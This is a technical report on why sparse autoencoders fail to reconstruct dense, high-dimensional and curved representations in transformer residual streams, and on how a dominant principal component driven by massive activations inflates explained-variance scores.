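# Why sparse autoencoders miss dense and distributed representations in deep transformer layers, and what gaps in explained variance show

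## Sparse, dense and distributed codes, and how a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a style of writing. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer how neural networks compute their outputs.

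Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They decomposed part of a one-layer language model into 4,096 directions and argued that the typical direction was interpretable. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) had surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

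The sum of directions never quite equals the original state, and some, but not all, published scores get worse in a model's later layers. The remaining error could be a failure of the method, an artefact of the scoring, or a sign that the model stores some information in a form that no sparse dictionary can reproduce with only a few directions. Distinguishing these explanations requires being precise about what an SAE takes as input and what it can output.

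### Activation vectors and features

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Many SAEs work on the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back. Information therefore persists until a later layer cancels it, and the vector at a deep layer mixes contributions from everything before it. The stream is also narrow. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers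 typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

How might a vector like that hold readable information? The usual answer is that *features*, the properties a model represents, correspond to directions. If "this text is in French" is a feature, it has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and, on each token, a strength $f_i$. The activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum:

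$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". That is suggestive, but it covers a few tidy properties, and nobody has an agreed list of a language model's features to check the idea against. Bricken and colleagues themselves took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description.

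An SAE's units are called *latents*, and each has its own direction. Much of the literature also calls these "features", which makes it easy to forget that the match between latents and features is in question.

### Superposition

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are *almost* perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. The *superposition* hypothesis is that models use this to store more features than they have dimensions. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference is small if few features are active at once.

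Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They generated artificial features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then recover them as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were active:

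- When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular axis each and dropped the other three.
- When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

In these toy models, how often a feature is active determines how the network stores it, before anyone trains an SAE. Rare features can share dimensions, but features that are always on need their own. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this applies to real networks.

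### Two meanings of "distributed"

People call a representation "distributed" either because many neurons carry a feature or because many tokens carry it. These two properties have little to do with each other.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to illustrate how neurons can represent objects. With four colours and four shapes, a *local code* gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own neuron, and one neuron is active at a time. A *sparse code* gives each colour and each shape a neuron, so it needs eight neurons, with two active at a time. A *dense code* numbers the 16 objects in binary on four neurons. It is the most compact of the three, but no neuron has a meaning on its own, and a linear readout generally cannot pick out "green". In the rest of this report, a *distributed code* means one that spreads a single feature over many neurons.

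In the residual stream, that kind of spreading depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If the whole stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave identically, but a feature that was on one coordinate would now be spread over all of them. An SAE's directions can rotate with the stream, leaving its reconstruction error and sparsity exactly the same, so spreading over neurons does not by itself make a feature harder for an SAE to represent.

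Now count tokens instead. Take a feature that touches every number in the vector but turns up on one token in 10,000, say a mention of a particular bridge. It is distributed and sparse, and researchers built SAEs for this case. Token position, meaning how far into the text a token stands, is different. Every token has a position, so a model that represents position does so on every token. That makes it a *dense signal*, however many or few neurons carry it. (The "dense" in "dense code" counts active neurons per object. The "dense" in "dense signal" counts tokens.)

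### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of latent activations, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction and adds up the results. In the version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

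The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with no sparsity penalty could rebuild its input without disentangling anything.

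Three ways of enforcing sparsity dominate the literature:

- The *L1 penalty*, the second term above, charges for the summed size of the latent activations, which drives weak ones to zero.
- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.
- *JumpReLU* sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and training penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

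The L1 penalty makes a latent activate too weakly, even when it is the right latent. For a feature of strength $a$ along one unit-length direction, a latent with activation $z$ has loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. This shrinkage adds to the reconstruction error. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed JumpReLU SAEs partly to avoid it. Some of the error in older SAEs therefore comes from the penalty and not from how the model stores information.

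Two numbers summarise a trained SAE. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents, and the ones they gave to human raters had an L0 near 20, 75 or 150, so roughly one latent in a thousand was active at most. L0 also puts a price on density. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 adds 0.0001 to L0, while a latent that fires on every token adds 1. One always-on latent uses as much of the budget as 10,000 rare ones. (SAEs do learn some latents that fire on a large share of tokens.)

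Raising $k$, the number of latents a TopK SAE can activate per input, lowers the reconstruction error but does not reliably improve the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ and only 23.4% at $k = 50$.

The other number is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

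Here $i$ runs over tokens and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector. *Explained variance* is $1 - \text{FVU}$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that FVU can also exceed 1. FVU sums error over all directions, so a single direction with very large variance can dominate the score. Delisle and Tan (2026) found this in several models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

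### Three directions in a plane

A small example with three features in two dimensions shows where this works and where it fails. The features' unit directions, $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, are 120 degrees apart. Toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues learn such triangles in training. Feature strengths are never negative. The SAE is given the correct dictionary, and its encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction and applies a ReLU.

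| True strengths | Activation vector | Encoder output | Sparsest exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0.6) | (0.20, 0.35) | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the other two dot products are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. The SAE therefore recovers the active feature perfectly, even though three features share two dimensions.

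When two features are active, the correct sparse code still exists and is unique, but the encoder activates the right latents at half their correct strength. Better weights cannot fix this. To give the correct value, latent 1 would have to compute $x_1 + x_2/\sqrt3$ when feature 2 is also active and $x_1 - x_2/\sqrt3$ when feature 3 is, but a ReLU unit computes a single linear function wherever it is active. TopK and JumpReLU do not help either, because both leave the surviving values unchanged.

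When all three directions are active, no method can recover their strengths from the vector. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength does not change the vector. The code (0.4, 0.4, 0) rebuilds the vector with zero error, but all three of its strengths are wrong.

How much these failures matter depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present on one token in 10,000, a given pair occurs together on one token in 100 million, and the failures have little effect. But if feature 3 is dense, feature 1 never appears alone. When feature 1 has strength 0.4 and feature 3 has strength 1, latent 1 receives $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and stays inactive, so the SAE misses feature 1 altogether. The offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ could absorb feature 3 if its strength were constant, but a signal like position varies from token to token.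 Retraining the encoder can shift the error but cannot remove it for every pair of features.

The two-feature failure is one case of a general result. Sparse coding searches for the best sparse code for each vector separately. An SAE instead applies one function to every vector, which takes less compute but loses accuracy. This loss is called the *amortisation gap*. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity must have such a gap, even where the correct sparse code is recoverable in principle.

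Bricken and colleagues still chose the weak encoder, partly for speed and partly because a stronger search might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Like the encoder, a layer of the model processes its input through a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. This is a fair argument for trusting the latents an SAE finds, but it offers less reassurance about the error, because the model has many layers in which to extract what a one-layer encoder misses.

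### Assumptions behind the method

An SAE can rebuild an activation vector cheaply, from latents that match the model's features, only if certain things are true of the model. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues caution, linear features in superposition do not guarantee that a learned dictionary is the unique correct one. The assumptions are:

1. Features are one-dimensional. Each feature has one direction and one strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies this as an implicit premise of the dictionary methods it studies.
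2. Few features are active at once. TopK adds a stricter condition, since it allots the same number of latents to every token, however simple or complicated the token is.
3. Features add linearly. The vector for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions, and neither changes the direction of the other.
4. One feed-forward encoder can find them. What this demands depends on the type of SAE, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so such a boundary must separate the tokens that have the feature from those that lack it. TopK needs features that differ in angle and that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

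## Signals that a few active directions cannot reproduce

Suppose an SAE can activate only 10 latents on each token. Some signals fit easily within that limit, even if every token carries them. Others would take up all 10 latents and still leave much of their variance unexplained. Whether a signal fits depends mostly on how many dimensions it fills.

### One dimension is cheap, a hundred are not

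If a signal varies along a single line, every token carries some amount $a$ of one direction, and one latent can reproduce the signal with $a$ as its activation. Latent activations cannot be negative, so if $a$ changes sign, the SAE needs either a second latent that points the opposite way or an offset that makes every amount positive. Either way, no token needs more than one active latent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent of this kind in *Tree SAE*. It aligned with the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most, and was active on 20% of test tokens. Cao and colleagues could not interpret it from those tokens, but it was an efficient way to reconstruct the signal because it accounted for only 0.2 of an L0 of 32.

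Now suppose that the signal fills $r$ dimensions, so $r$ independent amounts vary from token to token. Any set of fewer than $r$ latents can reach only a flat, lower-dimensional slice of that space. A finite dictionary has finitely many such sets, and their slices together miss almost every point. Exact reconstruction therefore takes at least $r$ active latents on almost every token that carries the signal, however wide the dictionary is. If a fraction $f$ of tokens carry the signal, it adds about $rf$ to L0. A 100-dimensional signal adds 0.01 if it appears on one token in 10,000, but 100 if it appears on every token, which is more than the total L0 of many SAEs.

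Approximate reconstruction needs fewer active latents than exact reconstruction. A 100-dimensional isotropic Gaussian is an unfavourable example because each coordinate is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so every direction has the same variance. Suppose an SAE has 200 latents for this case, one for each end of 100 perpendicular axes, and can activate 10 of them per token.

If it always used the same 10 axes, it would explain 10% of the variance. It does better by picking the 10 coordinates that happen to be largest on each token. With many coordinates, keeping the largest fraction $p$ of them explains a share

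$$p + 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

of the variance, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $t$ is the size that a coordinate exceeds, in either direction, with probability $p$. For $p = 0.1$, $t$ is 1.645 and $\varphi(t)$ is 0.103, which gives $0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44$. With exactly 100 coordinates the average is a little lower, about 43%. Reaching 90% would take about 45 active latents per token.

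In this example, 10 of the 200 latents are active on each token, so each one is active on 5% of tokens. A search for latents that are nearly always active would miss this dense signal, even though it is present on every token.

Would a wider dictionary help? Let the SAE choose a single latent from $N$ random directions. A direction at angle $\theta$ to the activation vector can explain a share $\cos^2\theta$ of its squared length. In $r$ dimensions, the chance that a random direction points the right way and explains more than a share $s$ is roughly

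$$\frac{(1-s)^{(r-1)/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi r s}}$$

For $r = 100$, this chance falls to 1 in 16,384 at $s \approx 0.14$, and to 1 in about a million at $s \approx 0.21$. The best match sometimes exceeds these values, so the averages are about 15% and 21%. Making the dictionary 64 times wider therefore raises the average by six percentage points.

Trained latents cannot do much better than random directions here. Each latent covers the activation vectors closest to it, and the $N$ latents together must cover the whole sphere of possible directions. Even if they could divide the sphere into $N$ equal round caps, the averages would rise only to about 16% and 22%.

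With 10 active latents, the wider dictionary does explain more of the activation vector. A TopK encoder would choose the 10 directions with the largest dot products with that vector, and their activations can then be rescaled by the best constant. The chosen directions all have a component along the activation vector, but their other components differ, so the errors partly cancel when the directions are added. If their mean squared cosine with the vector is $c$, they explain a share $10c/(10c + 1 - c)$. The value of $c$ is about 0.117 for the narrower dictionary and 0.185 for the wider one.

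| Dictionary for the 100-dimensional signal | Active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fixed axes | 10 | 10% |
| 100 axes, largest coordinates | 10 | 43% |
| 16,384 random directions | 1 | 15% |
| About a million random directions | 1 | 21% |
| 16,384 random directions | 10 | 57% |
| About a million random directions | 10 | 69% |

Those last two figures assume random directions, so the active latents don't represent anything, and a slightly different activation vector would select different ones. They also assume that every active latent goes to the Gaussian signal, whereas an SAE trained on a language model can reduce its error more by using latents for sparse features. Suppose a sparse feature and the Gaussian signal each contribute a squared length of 1 to some token. One latent can remove the sparse feature completely, but the best single latent out of a million removes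 only about a fifth of the Gaussian signal. Training will therefore tend to capture the sparse feature first and leave the high-dimensional signal in the error, which is one possible source of the error floor in SAE scaling laws.

SAEs do much better on real activation vectors, which are far from isotropic. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark results for several kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. TopK SAEs with about 173, 334 and 656 active latents explained 81.6%, 85.9% and 90.6% of the variance. Roughly doubling the number of active latents removed about a quarter of the remaining error the first time and a third the second time. The cap on active latents therefore does limit reconstruction, but we can't tell from these results whether the missing part is one high-dimensional signal or thousands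 of small sparse features, because either would shrink gradually as the cap rises.

Sharing the budget of active latents between tokens made no difference in this comparison. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so a complicated token can have more latents than a simple one. With 339 active latents on average, it also explained 85.9% of the variance. This would be expected if most tokens had too few latents, not just a few complicated ones, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

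*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports a much smaller gain in Llama 3.1 8B, where raising the budget of a TopK SAE from 64 to 256 active latents increased explained variance only from 85.2% to 86.2%. This is weak evidence that the activations themselves set a floor on the error, because training probably stopped short of the best solution. Doubling the dictionary's width at 64 active latents made reconstruction slightly worse, even though a wider dictionary can always copy a narrower one.

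### Curved features break into pieces

Many features with more than one dimension do not fill the space they span. For instance, if a model places the days of the week on a circle because they repeat in a cycle, the feature needs two dimensions but varies only along that circle.

Put the activation vectors evenly around a circle of radius 1, and give the SAE $m$ evenly spaced latents with one active at a time. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two latents, at an angle of $\pi/m$ from each. A point at angle $\theta$ from its nearest latent leaves $\sin^2\theta$ unexplained. Averaging over the circle gives

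$$\frac12 - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}$$

Four latents leave 18.2% unexplained, eight leave 5.0% and sixteen leave 1.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. If the SAE may activate two neighbours, even four latents can reproduce every point exactly, because any direction between two neighbours is a positive mixture of them. (The encoder still has to find the right mixture. A one-layer encoder only approximates it, for the same reason that it got the two-feature case wrong in the triangle example.)

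Making the dictionary 64 times wider cuts the error on the circle by a factor of about 4,000, but it cuts the error on the 100-dimensional Gaussian signal only from 85% to 79%. An SAE can therefore explain nearly all the variance of a circular feature, but it splits the feature into separate latents. A researcher who inspects the latents one at a time will see a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent, and nothing in either shows that the days form a cycle.

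The best-known evidence that language models contain such shapes comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). It defines a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if it does not split into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never occur together. Under this definition, two unrelated features do not count as a single two-dimensional feature. A search with SAEs found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used the circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday, so the circles are not just patterns in a plot that the models ignore.

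*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the search to other shapes. A *manifold*, loosely, is a curved, low-dimensional structure that the activation vectors appear to lie on. The experiments ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences from templates that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the last token's activation vector at layer 19. The vectors for days formed a circle, those for years a helix, those for colours a bowl-shaped surface, and those for temperatures a line.

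Moving an activation vector along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly. For temperature, the test measured the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". So the shapes affect behaviour, at least when an experimenter intervenes. But the sentences differ in little except the quantity being studied, which makes a clean shape easier to find than in ordinary text.

An SAE can *capture* a shape like this by using the same small group of latents at every point and varying their activations, or *tile* it by giving each stretch of the curve its own latents. On the circle, four latents with two active at a time come close to capture. The paper proves that capture is possible for a $k$-dimensional shape if the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span the space containing the shape and no two dictionary directions have a cosine above $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$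 and the limit is 1/3. Eight latents spaced evenly around the circle exceed this limit, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. The theorem also assumes an ideal search for the sparse code, which an SAE's encoder does not perform.

A synthetic test applied TopK SAEs with 512 latents to data that mixed a few of 48 known shapes at a time in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they scattered each shape over unrelated groups of latents. With more, many redundant latents were active at every point and each became less specific, which the paper calls *dilution*.

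The SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B were in the diluted state. When the most useful latents for reconstructing each shape were added one by one, explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so no compact group of latents had captured it. To represent years, for example, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. These latents preserve all the information about the year, but they have to be combined to recover it.

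Grouping the latents afterwards partly works. Latents that tile a shape need not point in similar directions, and grouping them by direction failed on three test shapes. A statistical model of which latents activate together or exclude one another did better. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found a group for scientific uncertainty that nobody had specified in advance. The paper still describes this as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

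This fragmentation makes latents harder to interpret, but it is a poor explanation for a large reconstruction error, because a few active latents can approximate a low-dimensional curve. A large share of the variance would go unexplained only if many such curves were present at once, or if the shapes varied in many dimensions.

### Size instead of direction

Some codes do not give each feature its own direction. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence they had just read. These networks read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward, and they stored each token at an order of magnitude set by its position in the sequence. Such codes are usually called "onion" representations because the positions form nested layers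 of different sizes.

In a simplified version, each token has its own perpendicular unit direction, and the network stores the first token at size 1 and the second at size 0.1. The sequence "A B" becomes $\mathbf{d}_A + 0.1\,\mathbf{d}_B$, and "B A" becomes $\mathbf{d}_B + 0.1\,\mathbf{d}_A$. An SAE with one latent per token can rebuild both vectors exactly with two active latents, but no latent means "the second token is B". Because both sequences activate the same two latents, a reader who records only which latents are active cannot tell the sequences apart.

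If the SAE activates just one latent, it keeps the large component and drops the small one, which contributes 0.01 out of a total squared length of 1.01. This leaves only about 1% of the squared length unexplained, but all information about the second token is in that 1%. An SAE can therefore explain nearly all of a signal's variance without preserving the information in it.

This result shows that networks can encode information by magnitude alone, but it is weaker evidence that language models do so. Csordás and colleagues found that only the smallest networks relied on magnitude alone, while larger ones learned ordinary linear representations. A transformer also has less need to encode information this way, because it keeps a separate activation vector for every token instead of compressing the whole sequence into one.

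### What goes wrong with a larger budget

Allowing more active latents may not recover the high-dimensional signals that a tight budget leaves out. Chen and colleagues ran the synthetic test, quoted earlier from Lamsiyah and colleagues, in which a larger budget made recovery much worse.

The experiment used 128 random feature directions in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs were sums of 3 features and the other half sums of 20, each scaled to length 1. The TopK SAEs trained on these inputs had 8,192 latents. Setting $K = 20$ active latents per input matches the number of features in the 20-feature inputs, while $K = 50$ is far more than the number of features in any input. A feature counts as recovered if at least one latent's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

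| Share of features recovered | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold (cosine of 0.8) | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| Stricter threshold (cosine of 0.9) | 98.4% | 24.2% | 23.4% |

The SAE with $K = 50$ missed three-quarters of the features at the stricter threshold but still found 121 of the 128 at the looser one. Its latents had tilted away from the features, mostly by 26 to 37 degrees (cosines of 0.9 to 0.8). One likely reason is that spare latents let the SAE rebuild a feature from several nearby directions, which reconstruction error does not penalise. Ten spare latents were enough to produce nearly all of this effect.

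The smallest $K$ in this test was 20, so the test does not show what happens when $K$ is too small, which is the more relevant question for dense signals. It also used a single configuration with an unusual mixture of inputs. The work's preprint, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), has an easier test in which every input contains exactly three of 4,096 features. In that test, TopK recovered features about as well as the preprint's proposed method. The harm from a wrong $K$ therefore seems to depend on the data, and a language model's true number of active features is unknown.

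Like the budget, uneven scaling of the axes can spoil recovery. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) mixed two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, then stretched some axes up to 100 times more than others. SAEs trained on the stretched data found directions with an average cosine of 0.50 to the true ones. Undoing the stretch before training raised this to 0.84. Stretching an axis by a factor of 100 multiplies the squared error from a mistake along it by 10,000, so the SAE uses its latents there.

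Theoretical guarantees mostly assume that dense signals are absent. In a 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues prove that features are identifiable from the data under several conditions, one of which limits how often features occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that means far below 1%. A feature that is always on accompanies every other feature 100% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to data with even one such feature.

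*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an exact solution for an idealised SAE and concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse. Slides for the work, whose authors include Zhang, Wang and Wang, distinguish *shrinking*, where a feature is recovered too weakly, from *vanishing*, where it is not recovered at all. Both occurred in the example with three directions in a plane. The analysis suggests that these failures are not limited to that two-dimensional example, although it too describes an idealised model rather than a trained language model.

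### Giving dense signals their own channel

An alternative to stretching one budget over everything is to stop charging for the dense part. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Discriminative Reconstruction via Simultaneous Dense and Sparse Coding*, outside the study of language models. They write each data vector as

$$\mathbf{y} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ must be sparse and $\mathbf{x}$ need not be. The columns of $B$ play the part of an SAE's dictionary, and the columns of $A$ span a small space in which every direction is free. If $A$ covered the 100 dimensions of the Gaussian signal above, it would reproduce that signal perfectly without a single active latent.

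It is hard to decide what belongs in the dense part and what belongs in the sparse part. If a sparse feature lies inside the space that $A$ spans, the dense part can absorb it without penalty, and it disappears from the sparse code. Tasissa and colleagues proved that the split is unique under a condition on the smallest angle between the spaces that $A$ and $B$ span, and that a standard convex optimisation recovers both parts under further conditions.

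An autoencoder built on this model removed noise from natural images better than networks based on sparse coding alone. The dense part learned the smooth, low-frequency content, and the sparse part learned the fine detail. There was also a trade-off, since the dense part helped with reconstruction while the sparse part carried more of the information useful for classification.

In a language model, a free dense channel would take only a small part of most sparse features. In Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, a 100-dimensional channel would take about 4% of the squared length of a randomly placed feature. The bigger problem is interpretation. The channel produces 100 numbers per token, but any rotation of its axes reconstructs equally well, so there is no reason to read one set of axes rather than another. Removing PC1 before training is the one-dimensional version of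 the same idea, where the axis is at least unambiguous.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), is a milder version. It keeps ordinary latents but divides them into groups with different target frequencies, typically from 50% of inputs down to 0.1% or less. During training, it lowers the bias of any latent that is active more often than its target, which makes it more selective, and raises the bias of latents that are almost never active. Common signals can then have latents that are often active, and each input can use as many latents as it needs.

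In the synthetic test with 128 features, GBA recovered all of them at the stricter threshold, but this depended on having suitable target frequencies. Each feature was present in about 9% of inputs. When Chen and colleagues capped the targets at 1%, forcing latents to be much rarer than the features, recovery fell to 3.9%, far below that of any of the TopK SAEs.

The results on Gemma 2 2B support the same conclusion. GBA explained 90.2% of the variance with 309 active latents, while TopK explained 85.9% with 334. With only 133 active latents, GBA matched TopK's result with 334. In separate experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, setting the highest target frequency to 5% increased the reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to frequent features that the SAE could no longer recover. This is the most direct evidence here that limiting how often latents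 may be active worsens reconstruction in a real language model, but it does not show how many dimensions those frequent signals fill.

Despite its better reconstruction, GBA did worse on one of the benchmark's tests, which checks whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier. At 133 active latents, GBA scored 0.107, while the other SAEs of similar sparsity scored between 0.209 and 0.391. Chen and colleagues had assigned most latents very low target frequencies to reach such a low L0, and they suspect that this left the SAE without latents for the cues that the test tries to delete.

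## What explained variance measures and what it hides

The comparisons so far have relied on explained variance, which a single high-variance direction can dominate. If that direction accounts for nearly all the variance, an SAE can get a nearly perfect score by reproducing it and little else.

### A weighted average over directions

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the unit direction of PC1. Every vector splits into a part along $\mathbf{v}$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Applying this to both the numerator and the denominator of FVU gives

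$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $w$ is PC1's share of the variance. $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the error along PC1 as a fraction of the variance along PC1, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the same ratio for all the other directions together. SAEs usually reproduce a dominant PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

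If the first principal component (PC1) holds half of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE misses twice as large a share of the remaining variance as the overall score suggests. If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, that share is 10 times as large, and at 99.9% it is 1,000 times as large.

Delisle and Tan tested how much this matters in ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen 2.5 7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the residual stream in the middle of each model, usually five per model with different random seeds. They compared the two errors on held-out text in nine of the models, and the formula predicted the ratio to within 0.2%. Results for six of the nine are below.

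| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

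In Qwen, only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAE misses 33% of that, or 0.037% of the total, so it explains 99.96%. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and output the average for everything else would be nearly useless, because it would pass on only one number per token, but it would still explain 99.89%. The difference in explained variance between that SAE and a perfect one is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

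The score can also rank SAEs in the wrong order. The Gemma 2 9B SAE's total FVU is 180 times the Qwen SAE's, yet the Qwen SAE misses a larger share of the variance outside PC1. Any comparison between models, or between layers of one model, has this problem if PC1's share of the variance differs between them.

These SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only five million distinct tokens. A larger dictionary trained on more data would probably miss less than 33%. But the ratio depends only on $w$, so it would stay the same as long as the SAE reproduced PC1 well.

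### Where the dominant direction comes from

PC1 dominates because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, each the attention or feed-forward part of a layer, write the massive activations into the residual stream. The stream carries them through most of the model until a few late blocks add similar values with the opposite sign.

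Qwen 2.5 7B has 56 blocks. Blocks 8 and 10, both feed-forward, write the massive activations, and blocks 54 and 55 cancel them. Delisle and Tan looked for the earlier feed-forward blocks with the largest output along PC1 and also found blocks 8 and 10.

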